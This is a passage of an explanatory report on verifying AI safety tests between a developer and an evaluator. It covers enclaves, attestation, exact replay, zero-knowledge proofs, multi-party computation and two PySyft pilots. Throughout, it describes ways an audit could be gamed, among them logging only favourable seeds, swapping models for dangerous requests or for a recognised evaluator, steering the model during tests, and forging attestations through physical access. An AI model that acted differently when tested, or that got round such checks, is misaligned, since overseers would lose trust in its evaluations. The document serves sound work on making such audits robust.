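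Model size is a much bigger obstacle. The prototype could only just handle a compressed model with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny compared with leading models. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's own engineers, put the computing overhead of an H100 enclave below 5 percent. If that figure holds for safety tests, speed is no longer a serious objection for any model that fits on one chip.

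The enclave seems to have had little effect on the answers. The scores in the first two columns are close, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random choices in generating text. Compression and a smaller limit on input length account for the gap between these scores and the GPU's. That gap weakens one use they suggest for the first step, auditing the compressed model and then releasing the full one. The signed statement shows where the compressed model came from, but not that the two models behave alike, and their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points.

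Toxicity looks more reassuring, with 12 toxic answers out of 500 in the enclave and 13 on the GPU. But 12 out of 500 is compatible with a true rate from about 1.4 to 4.1 percent, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial change. The test was also undemanding, since fewer than 2 percent of the ToxicChat messages were attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The prototype shows that the method works on a small model, but attesting a score doesn't make a weak test more informative. Bicakci makes the same point about using attested AI systems to judge grant applications, where attestation shows which model processed which input but not whether its judgement was good.

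The threat model covers attackers who intercept or fake messages, control the machine, or have physical access to it. It excludes attacks that only stop the service, such as switching off the enclave before an unwelcome result reaches the log. It also does not rule out that customers could copy aspects of the model by asking it enough questions.

Amazon both designs Nitro Enclaves and runs the cloud that hosts them, so an audit on this hardware can't rely on the assumption that the chip maker and the cloud company won't collude. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can decide which attestation to believe. They acknowledge that this makes results harder to fake but secrets easier to steal. Suppose there are three makers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance that its enclave is broken. An attacker could fake all three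 results only if all three enclaves were broken, which has a probability of 0.1 percent. But one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights and the questions, and the probability that at least one is broken is 27 percent.

Later work extends the approach. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses CPU and GPU enclaves together to attest to properties of large generative models, even when a dataset is too big for the enclave's memory and has to stay in untrusted storage. *Proof-of-Guardrail* applies attestation to the safety checks around an AI agent. This is closer to what A needs, because A's claim is about a filter as well as a set of weights.

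### A hash for every release

A proposal from August 2026 would apply these tools to every model a company deploys. It starts from the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Outsiders who read a safety case can't confirm that the company tested the system they are using, or that its record of the test is complete. The proposal contrasts this with commercial operating systems, which are also proprietary but increasingly come with a list of components and their hashes.

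Under the proposal, a company would do three things:

- include an identity hash in the name of each version it puts into service, and run the model so that others can reproduce its answers exactly
- run the safety tests inside an enclave that keeps a permanent record, with full transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation
- place an identical copy of the system in escrow, to be made public on a schedule fixed in advance

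The hash would reveal silent updates if companies reported it honestly, though like any commitment it doesn't prove which model gave an answer. An outsider also learns less from it than from a program's measurement, which B can trace back to code that a person can read. A hash of the weights shows only whether two files are identical, and nobody can tell whether the weights are safe by reading them.

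Recording the tests in an enclave would stop A from editing a transcript afterwards, but not from publishing only the best of several runs. That risk is greatest with tests that A writes itself, because A can't run B's secret test without B. Full transcripts also contain the questions, so B would want them encrypted for as long as it wanted to reuse the test. Transcripts about biological weapons might never be safe to publish.

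Escrow is the most ambitious part. The custodian could, for example, release the old model once publicly available models have overtaken it on every risk the company tracks, so that publishing it adds no new danger. Anyone could then compute the hash and rerun the tests. The prospect of being found out on a foreseeable date would deter a company from secretly swapping models, but the discovery might come years after customers had relied on the model. Somebody would also have to decide when the release condition was met, and until then the custodian would hold a file that many people would like to steal. Before release, zero-knowledge proofs could provide some assurance by showing that the committed model produced a certain answer.

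Companies will probably resist publishing their weights on any schedule, since even an old model can reveal design secrets. Letting an auditor examine the escrowed copy if a dispute arises would instead keep most of the deterrent and require much less of them.

### Can anyone reproduce an answer exactly?

The identity hash depends on replay. An auditor would run the same prompt through the committed weights, and a different answer would mean that the company had used a different model. This works only if the same model always gives the same answer, and often it doesn't. Companies usually deliberately randomize the choice among likely next words, though recording the random numbers makes those choices repeatable. Answers can also differ because of rounding.

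Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes several customers' prompts together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the size of the batch affects the order in which GPUs add numbers. If two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. A's answer to B can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service.

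*BlockLock* (2026) measured the effect on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, split across two GPUs. Repeated runs of the same request always matched when the server handled one request at a time. With ordinary batching, 72.4 percent of pairs of runs matched in batches of two, 43.6 percent in batches of four and 21.8 percent in batches of eight. An auditor who required an exact match would have wrongly rejected nearly four in five pairs from the batches of eight. Keeping the layout of the batches fixed brought agreement back to 100 percent.

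Earlier fixes slowed text generation. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical outputs from the model Qwen3-8B, but the basic version of its method processed about 61.5 percent less text in the same time, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* reduces this slowdown by enforcing a fixed order only for requests that need it. It generates text in the normal way, recomputes it in the fixed order before releasing it, and goes back if the two results differ. In a safety check, however, if only some requests have to be reproducible, A can guess which ones an auditor might replay and take more care with those, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a test.

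Besides batch size, variation also comes from servers splitting long prompts into pieces and reusing earlier work when two prompts begin the same way. *Vosti* (2026) tested such cases on two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, and found mismatches in both, even in the modes meant to prevent them. A system built specifically to prevent mismatches passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models.

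Exact replay is therefore possible, at least for fairly small models, if the company plans for it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got results identical to the last bit by fixing the type of chip, the software versions, the number format and the number of chips sharing the work. An auditor who opens the escrowed file several years later will need the old software and the same type of GPU, so the company should put the software in escrow too, and somebody should keep a few of the chips.

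An attested test run doesn't need to be replayed. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a signed report tied an outcome to the state of the machine that produced it. Verification failed when the experimenters substituted a forged outcome. Attestation works even if the model chooses its words at random and would never give the same answer again. Replay is useful mainly for checking the ordinary servers that customers use, and it requires access to the weights. Before any release from escrow, only A, a custodian, or another enclave has that access.

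### When someone can reach the machine

Enclaves became harder to rely on in 2025 and 2026, when several research teams used physical access to the machine to break the enclaves' guarantees. The first attacks targeted an older Intel technology. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended their attack to current server platforms, as Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges. SecurityWeek reported that this work affected current enclaves from Intel and AMD. It also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the CPU enclave.

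In September 2026 a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google announced another attack, which required control of the server's software and brief physical access. It gave the team full control of machines protected by Intel's TDX and let them forge attestations, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. It had a more limited effect on AMD's version. The weakness is in the hardware, so a simple software update can't remove it.

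The assumption that nobody hostile could touch the machine failed. A forged attestation is especially serious for a safety test because it can pass all three of B's checks even though the approved software never ran. The signature comes from a genuine key, the measurement matches the expected value and the nonce is fresh.

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of their enclaves' protection. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against tampering. It advises customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. AMD has occasionally gone further. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates against a different physical attack, although AMD considers that one out of scope too.

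These replies match the companies' earlier documents but contradict what some AI researchers have assumed. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. Schnabl and colleagues say their system keeps out physical attackers. Their prototype ran on Amazon's technology, which this research does not name, but they also propose moving to Intel's, AMD's or NVIDIA's. On those chips, their claim about physical attackers would no longer hold.

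The machine's location now matters a great deal to A and B. A might be able to read B's questions and sign a false result if the machine is in A's data centre, while B might be able to copy the weights if it is in B's. A cloud company with no stake in the outcome is a better host, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a second signed statement that identifies the machine as part of a known cloud company's platform. The proposal assumes that such companies won't attack their own machines because they have a reputation to lose.

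A secure machine does not help if B's questions go to a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a supposedly verified connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The weakness affected systems already in use, including one that Meta runs for WhatsApp. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented the diversion.

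Unlike ordinary cloud customers, A and B need the machine for only a short time, so they could agree on a particular server, inspect it together beforehand and each post someone beside it until the test is over.

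## Cryptographic proofs and statistical re-checks

An attested test result is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it. With a zero-knowledge proof, B doesn't have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. A commits to its weights, runs the test on any computer, and publishes a proof that the committed model gave those answers. B can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

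### How to prove a test result

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete system of this kind. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check later without contacting its maker. A first translates its model into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. A setup program turns the list into two files, a large proving key for A and a small verification key for B. A then runs the test in the usual way and produces a proof for each request and answer.

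B receives the requests, the answers, the proofs, the verification key and a hash of the weights. B can also learn the model's general architecture from the equations. A keeps the weights and the intermediate numbers. B's computer checks each proof against the verification key and confirms that every proof contains the same hash. B then calculates the score from the answers.

If A worries that a competitor could train a copy of the model on the published answers, it can add a proof that also covers the scoring and reveals only the total. South and colleagues expect this to be simple when scoring means comparing two labels, and much harder when it means running code that the model wrote. A's filter would be an easy case if it outputs only "block" or "allow". If another language model has to judge whether an answer was dangerous, A has to prove that model's calculations too.

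Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows why checking can take so much less effort than computing. Suppose A claims that multiplying the matrices X and W gives Y. B picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

X(Wr) = Yr

The two sides always agree if Y is right. If any entry of Y is wrong, the chance that they still agree is at most about one in two billion when the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near two billion. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product in the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. This simple version requires B to see W. Proof systems get a similar effect with numbers that A has committed to but not revealed. They derive the random choices from a hash of the commitments, so A can't know the choices before it has fixed its numbers.

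### From toy models to 400 billion parameters

South and colleagues' system worked only for very small models. It took 0.1 seconds to prove one run of a simple regression, but 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to prove one run of nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters. A verifier could check the nanoGPT proof in under three seconds, but the proving key took up 219 gigabytes. A language model also runs once for every token it writes, and each run needed its own proof.

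*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extended the idea to training. Its protocol, ZkAudit, first proves that a developer trained a model of known architecture on a hidden but committed dataset. The auditor can then check anything that a program can compute from the data and the weights. In principle, B could use this to find out whether its test questions were in A's training data. The protocol does not protect against data poisoning before training.

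Another 2024 system, zkLLM, could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put its proving time at around 15 minutes for a model of that size. Small models have since become much faster to prove. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports 14 seconds on a laptop for a nanoGPT the same size as South and colleagues' model. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, proved GPT-2 in about 22 seconds, but *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 for the large version, so proving time still depends greatly on the choice of system and precision.

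The largest advance came in November 2026, when Anthropic released FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026).

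The same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved models with about 32 billion parameters on a single graphics card, and with longer texts.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s for one run | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Models with up to 13 billion | About 15 minutes for one run | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
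| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 tokens per second | 19 MB per 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

If B's 200 requests and their answers filled 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve could prove them all in about half an hour. B would need nearly an hour to check the proofs one after another, at 17 seconds each on 24 processor threads. Generating proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. This overhead is small for a single safety test, though it would be a heavy burden for a service with millions of customers.

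The coverage of each proof matters more here than speed. Under FlashProve's default policy, a proof covers only one token, the most likely next one. An optional policy covers every token of a reply but applies a looser standard than "most likely". Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts truncated replies, so A could cut off an answer just before it turned dangerous and still present a valid proof. Prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which rules out long conversations and agents.

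Sable has none of these three gaps. Its proofs cover every token, the random choices among likely words, and the rule for when to stop, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. B's test needs only 200, but each would reveal something to a competitor, so Sable currently suits models whose weights are already public. A would want FlashProve's secrecy and Sable's coverage, but neither system offers both.

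B also has to trust some of FlashProve's software. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol and a slow reference version of the verifier. The fast verifier, which B would use, has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the reference version on every test proof. Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

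### A whole-number copy of the model

Companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding varies with the batch, so there is no single correct result to prove. FlashProve and Sable avoid this problem by replacing the model with an integer version that rounds in a fixed way, and proving that version's calculation.

The integer version is a slightly different model. Solberg reports that FlashProve's most likely token differed from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. For Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7 percent. If differences are independent and occur at 6.8 percent of positions, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the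 integer model's top choice at every position.

A therefore can't run the test on its normal servers and prove the answers exactly afterwards. It has to test the integer version, and the result applies to the model customers use only if they get that version too or somebody shows that the two versions behave alike. Serving the integer version seems feasible. Solberg's software generated text as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and at 79 percent of that version's speed when handling 32 at once. On two other Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on academic questions and school maths. These scores are weak evidence of whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after conversion, so B should insist on testing the version that customers will use.

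Solberg also notes that some inputs might fall outside the range the integer version can handle, in which case no proof exists. Solberg's tests found no such input, but someone who knows the weights could search for one. A and B should agree in advance to count a missing proof as a failed test, or A could blame technical limits whenever it disliked an answer.

### Keeping the questions secret too

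A zero-knowledge proof can keep A's weights secret but not B's questions, because A has to see the questions to run the model on them. If B revealed them only after A had committed to a model, A could not tune that version to them, but B could hardly use them again.

Secure multi-party computation avoids this by splitting every number between the two companies. To share the number 20, a program might give A the random number 73 and B the number 47. Neither number reveals anything alone, but they add up to 120, which leaves 20 once the hundreds are dropped. The companies can add two shared numbers by each adding its own parts, but multiplying them requires exchanging messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Homomorphic encryption, in which A computes on B's encrypted question, needs far fewer messages but much more computing.

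In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) measured how much secrecy slows down a private benchmark. They ran Llama2-7B on 5,153 passages. Each passage took 0.0530 seconds with a trusted third party, which sees everything, and 0.0535 seconds in an enclave. Multi-party computation took 12.27 seconds per passage, about 230 times as long as the third party, and the slowdown for one of the other models they tried was more than 1,400-fold.

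The multi-party run on Llama2-7B also sent about 199,000 gigabytes between the two machines, or 39 gigabytes per passage. Their connection would need about 13 seconds to carry each passage's data, so the network probably limited the speed and faster chips would help little. At 12 seconds a run, B's 200 requests would take about 40 minutes if each answer were a single token. If each answer had 500 tokens and every token took 12 seconds, the test would take two weeks.

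Multi-party systems are slow, and the most efficient ones also assume that both sides run the agreed software faithfully. That is a lot to assume of competitors, since A could feed in a better-behaved model. Stronger versions drop this assumption but are less efficient. Rajore and colleagues add that B would have to prove in zero knowledge that it used the questions it had committed to, whereas an enclave can check this directly.

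Newer work has reduced the computing resources needed for parts of the problem. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that a system that already uses secret computation can add verification with little extra overhead. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, let a user with 179 megabytes of storage run the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on somebody else's computer. But their method is for models with public weights, so it would protect B's questions and not A's model. When a test must keep both secret, enclaves are still the only option that can handle long answers with low overhead.

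### Checking a sample

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full proofs suit occasional audits, while sampling and enclaves are better for a constant stream of requests. A safety test before release is an occasional audit, while checking that customers later get the same model is closer to a constant stream. Several researchers have looked for ways to prove or repeat only part of the computation.

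*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the company's normal floating-point software unchanged. The company commits to a record of its calculation, a hash selects random pieces of that record, and the company proves only those pieces, with a small allowance for rounding. One such proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) similarly proves randomly selected layers of the network, and includes a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

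Song's default settings accept a response even if just under half of the calculation is wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, which makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. The default is reasonable against a company that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, because nearly every piece of the calculation would then be wrong. But A's incentive is to look safer, so it would willingly run the full calculation and then replace the first few tokens of a dangerous answer with a refusal. Song expressly excludes small changes like this from its guarantee.

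Anchuri and colleagues check a single path through the network. A commits to every intermediate value, called an activation. B picks one output at random and checks that it follows from the values that feed into it:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here a_j is the value B is checking, the a_i are the values feeding into it, the w_ij are the weights that connect them, and φ is a fixed function. B then picks one of the a_i at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds. In experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the check caught the natural ways of faking the values. But it reveals some of the weights, and in theory it is guaranteed to detect only models that behave very differently. A version of A's model with slightly more refusal training might not differ enough to be detected.

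### Running the test again

An auditor who has the weights can also rerun the requests behind a random sample of A's logged answers. Comparing the text is unreliable because rounding alone can change an answer, as the replay experiments with batches of eight showed. Feeding the recorded answer back into the model and comparing the numbers at each position works better, because an early difference then doesn't alter everything after it.

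*TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, stores a fingerprint of a model's activations as it answers. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the uncompressed activations. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. MATS, a research training programme, lists a related method, Activation-DiFR, which almost perfectly distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original using only two output tokens.

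Any such test needs a tolerance wide enough for honest rounding errors, so changes smaller than that will go unnoticed. Song estimated that with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a company could skip 34 to 55 percent of the computation and stay within the tolerance by ignoring words that have little weight in the model's attention calculation. This matters less to B than to a customer who paid for the full calculation, because a change that turns an answer into a refusal is usually large. If the committed model would have answered the question, it gives the opening words of a refusal a low probability, which should stand out when the auditor re-runs that request. The greater risk is that the auditor's sample doesn't include the request.

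A could also skew the results by choosing which random seed to log. Suppose the model refuses a certain request only 30 percent of the time. If A tried ten seeds, it would have a 97 percent chance of getting at least one refusal, and it could log only a seed that produced one. Every re-run with that seed would reproduce the refusal. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies, and A and B could do the same in any test that records seeds.

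Re-running an unreleased model also requires a trusted auditor or an enclave with access to the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Anchuri and colleagues describe a variant with two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, the servers repeatedly halve the disputed part of the calculation until a referee has only one step to check. This takes about 20 rounds for a calculation of a million steps. The referee needs very little computing power, but A would have to trust a second company with its weights.

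### Recognising a model from its answers

If B has access only to A's interface, it can still send the same prompts many times and compare the answers with those of the model it expects. Suppose A's model says "yes" to a certain prompt 60 percent of the time and a substitute does so 50 percent of the time. B needs about 216 answers for this difference to be three times its standard error. If A sends only one request in ten to the substitute, the average falls by one percentage point, and B needs about 21,600 answers. Song likewise notes that the visible text alone doesn't reveal substitution at low rates.

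If the model is unreleased, B also has no independent copy to compare it with. B can check whether the interface in June behaves as it did in March, but not whether either version is the one A committed to. Choosing the right prompts is also difficult. When Fable 5 refused a task, it handed the task to an older model, so an identity test made up of harmless questions would have missed the switch. A company that wanted to cheat could switch models only for dangerous requests, or only when it recognised the evaluator's account. Identity tests are therefore most useful as an easy way to detect accidental or careless changes.

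### A valid proof of a weak test

South and colleagues concede that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A developer could prove that its filter blocked all 200 test requests, even though every request was blunt and easy to recognise. It could also test 27 versions in private and publish a proof only for the one that happened to score best.

Elicitation is even harder to capture in a proof, because a skilled tester looks for weaknesses in each answer and uses them to decide what to try next, so no one can write the sequence down beforehand. The "predict, then prove" approach from South and colleagues helps somewhat, since the model answers at once and the proof follows later. B could explore freely and then demand proofs only for the answers that matter. If B found a way past the filter, A could not deny it once the answer was proved. If B found nothing, the proofs would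 confirm that A's model gave those answers, but a better tester might still have got through.

An auditor can at least look at some of the questions. Rajore and colleagues suggest that B commit to each question separately and that the auditor open 100 of them at random. If all 100 are good, the auditor can conclude that at least 95 percent of the full set is good, with less than a one percent chance of error. This requires B to reveal those 100 questions to the auditor, who must know enough about biological weapons to tell a hard question from an easy one.

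## Two pilots between organisations, 2024 and 2026

An enclave or a proof helps A and B only after they agree on what to run. Somebody at each company has to read the code, satisfy the lawyers and security staff, and approve the test. Two pilots, in 2024 and 2026, tried this between real organisations. Both used an NVIDIA H100 enclave and PySyft, an open-source program from the non-profit OpenMined.

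PySyft lets a researcher run code on data that the owner never hands over. The owner puts the private file on a server, which OpenMined calls a Datasite, along with a fake file in the same format. The researcher writes code that works on the fake file and submits it. If the owner approves, PySyft runs the code on the real file and sends back only the result. According to the case study *OpenMined* on the British government's website, OpenMined installed PySyft at LinkedIn and DailyMotion, then used it to give four outside researchers access to online platforms' recommendation systems, in a project that ended in November 2023.

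In a safety test, the questions are private as well as the model, so the two files have to meet in an enclave.

### A rehearsal with public files

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a rehearsal that OpenMined held with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a collection of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Both were already public, so a leak would have harmed nobody. The main aim was to find out how two organisations could agree on a computation, and the security of the enclave was secondary.

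Anthropic and the institute each set up a few servers with a Datasite, which held the stand-in and a mock version of it. The enclave ran on a third machine, rented from Microsoft Azure, with an AMD processor and an H100. Before the machines could communicate, the organisations had to change their firewall rules and explicitly approve each connection.

A researcher from either side could then look at the mock model and mock questions and write the test in Python. The researcher submitted the code with policies on what inputs it could take, who would receive the output and under what conditions it could run. Staff at both organisations read the code and policies and signed their approval, and they could also check the enclave's attestation. The Datasites sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections only after both organisations had approved. The enclave ran the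 code, sent the results to the researcher who had proposed the test, and shut down. Both sides could consult a log of every action.

With everybody on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 percent of the total. People spent the other 27 minutes writing the test and agreeing to it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues thought that ordinary engineering could reduce the machine time, and regarded the 27 minutes as their main finding.

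For A and B, 27 minutes is probably a minimum. The lawyers and security staff had little to object to because the model and questions were public. The team also listed each organisation's internal approval time as a measure, but gave no figure for it. The code was easy to review because both sides could read all of it, including GPT-2's full architecture.

The effort also has to be repeated, because a tester looking for a way past A's filter changes approach after every few answers. If each change requires new code and another call, ten rounds would take about four and a half hours of everybody's time. A and B could instead approve a program that accepts new questions from B while it runs. A would then want to limit the number of questions, since a competitor with unlimited answers could use them to train a copy of the model.

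### Secret questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The pilot that Google announced in August 2026 involved real secrets. Two outside organisations separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. They were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that it makes no sense for companies to "check their own homework on safety and security".

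AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language. AVERI used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms, and most members of the groups that designed the benchmark had not seen them. They covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute brought its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

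The test ran on a single machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that supports TDX and one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google's software streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave. Anyone who reads these details can estimate the model's maximum size. If all the weights were in the H100's memory at two bytes each, the model has fewer than 40 billion parameters, and at one byte each it has fewer than 80 billion. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Google evidently didn't mind revealing this about a small model that was more than a year old, but A might not want B to know the size of its next product.

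Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers the prompts and the evaluation code, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
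5. Each uploads its private files and its code, and may black out sensitive parts of the code.
6. Each receives the other's code, with confirmation that the blacked-out parts use only permitted functions, then reads it and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they have agreed.

In the 2024 rehearsal, the private files moved only after both sides had approved the code. In the 2026 pilot they arrived earlier, so their protection depended on the enclave's software waiting for the second approval. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 neither checked approved code for dangerous operations nor isolated it properly, so safety depended on the people who read the code. The 2026 pilot used version 0.10.

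The evaluator receives only overall figures in the general scheme, but in the pilot AVERI decrypted the individual answers and its staff graded them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and neither evaluator saw the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

People at AVERI graded the answers, so attestation could show at most which software produced them. Anyone relying on a score would have to trust AVERI's graders. MLCommons normally grades AILuminate with a group of AI models. If those models had run inside the enclave, the attestation would have covered the grading too, although AI graders also make mistakes.

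Google also couldn't see what AVERI was asking its model about weapons. That posed little risk with Flash-Lite, but A might be testing a far more capable model with its safeguards switched off. A double-blind test requires the developer to go without the kind of records that Anthropic began keeping in 2026 to detect misuse, so A would probably agree to one only with an evaluator whose staff and security it had already vetted.

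### Running code that the other side cannot read

An enclave protects its user from the cloud company, but A and B also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave can provide this, using the classic puzzle of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that takes two bank balances, reports whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

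This works because the millionaires can read the whole program. A and B can't, because A's code reveals the design of its model and B's code may reveal what B is looking for.

This is why A blacks out its secret passages and lets them use only functions on an approved list. These functions come from free libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, which anyone can inspect. Some functions in these libraries can send data over a network, so the list includes only those that calculate. A tool called syft-restrict checks the blacked-out passages against the list.

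Suppose A's filter multiplies some of the model's internal numbers by a secret array, adds up the results and blocks the request if the total is above a threshold. B would learn that the hidden passage uses multiplication, addition and comparison, but not which layer the numbers come from, what is in the array or what the threshold is. B would also know that the passage can't open a connection or write a file, since none of the three functions can.

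The list addresses B's fear of a leak, but not its fear of a rigged test. Researchers can steer a model, changing how it behaves, by adding an array of numbers to its activations while it runs. Any useful list would have to include addition, so A could hide code that makes the model more cautious during B's test, and the tool would pass it. To rule this out, A would have to commit to a hash of its complete code, including the hidden parts, and somebody would have to confirm that the released product uses the same code.

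B can black out parts of its evaluation code in the same way, but the list of permitted functions must be stricter. Those functions must not leak A's intellectual property either, and that condition is harder to define. B could use its hidden code to smuggle information out in the result it is entitled to receive. The size of the result limits how much can leak. A percentage with two decimal places can take 10,001 values, so one run can carry at most about 13 bits of information. Two hundred answers of 500 tokens each come to roughly 400 kilobytes. That is only a 40,000th of the size of the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, but it is more than enough to describe the model's architecture. A would therefore prefer B to receive only a score, but human graders like AVERI's need the full answers.

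### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot applied this method to only some of the code. Covering all of it would have required Google to run Flash-Lite using only functions from open-source libraries, but Google uses some of its own. The team decided that replacing them was too large an engineering job for the project, so some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor checked against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

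AVERI also couldn't fully check the operating system because outsiders can't reproduce its builds. But Google publishes the measurements customers should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process.

Finally, the pilot relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means an evaluator has to trust Google more, and say that future work will return to these problems.

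These gaps matter more because they all involve the same company. Google developed the model, so it had a direct interest in the result, and it also ran the cloud and verified the attestation. It might have been able to cheat without a chip manufacturer's help, since its own verification service could in principle certify a machine running different software. Google also controlled access to the building, so it could have attempted the physical attacks that have defeated such enclaves.

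Nothing suggests that Google did any of this, and doing so would have meant risking a scandal just to see some questions about an old, small model. AVERI's decision to go ahead was therefore reasonable for a pilot. But B would have good reason to refuse the same terms if A were about to launch a competing product and needed a good result.

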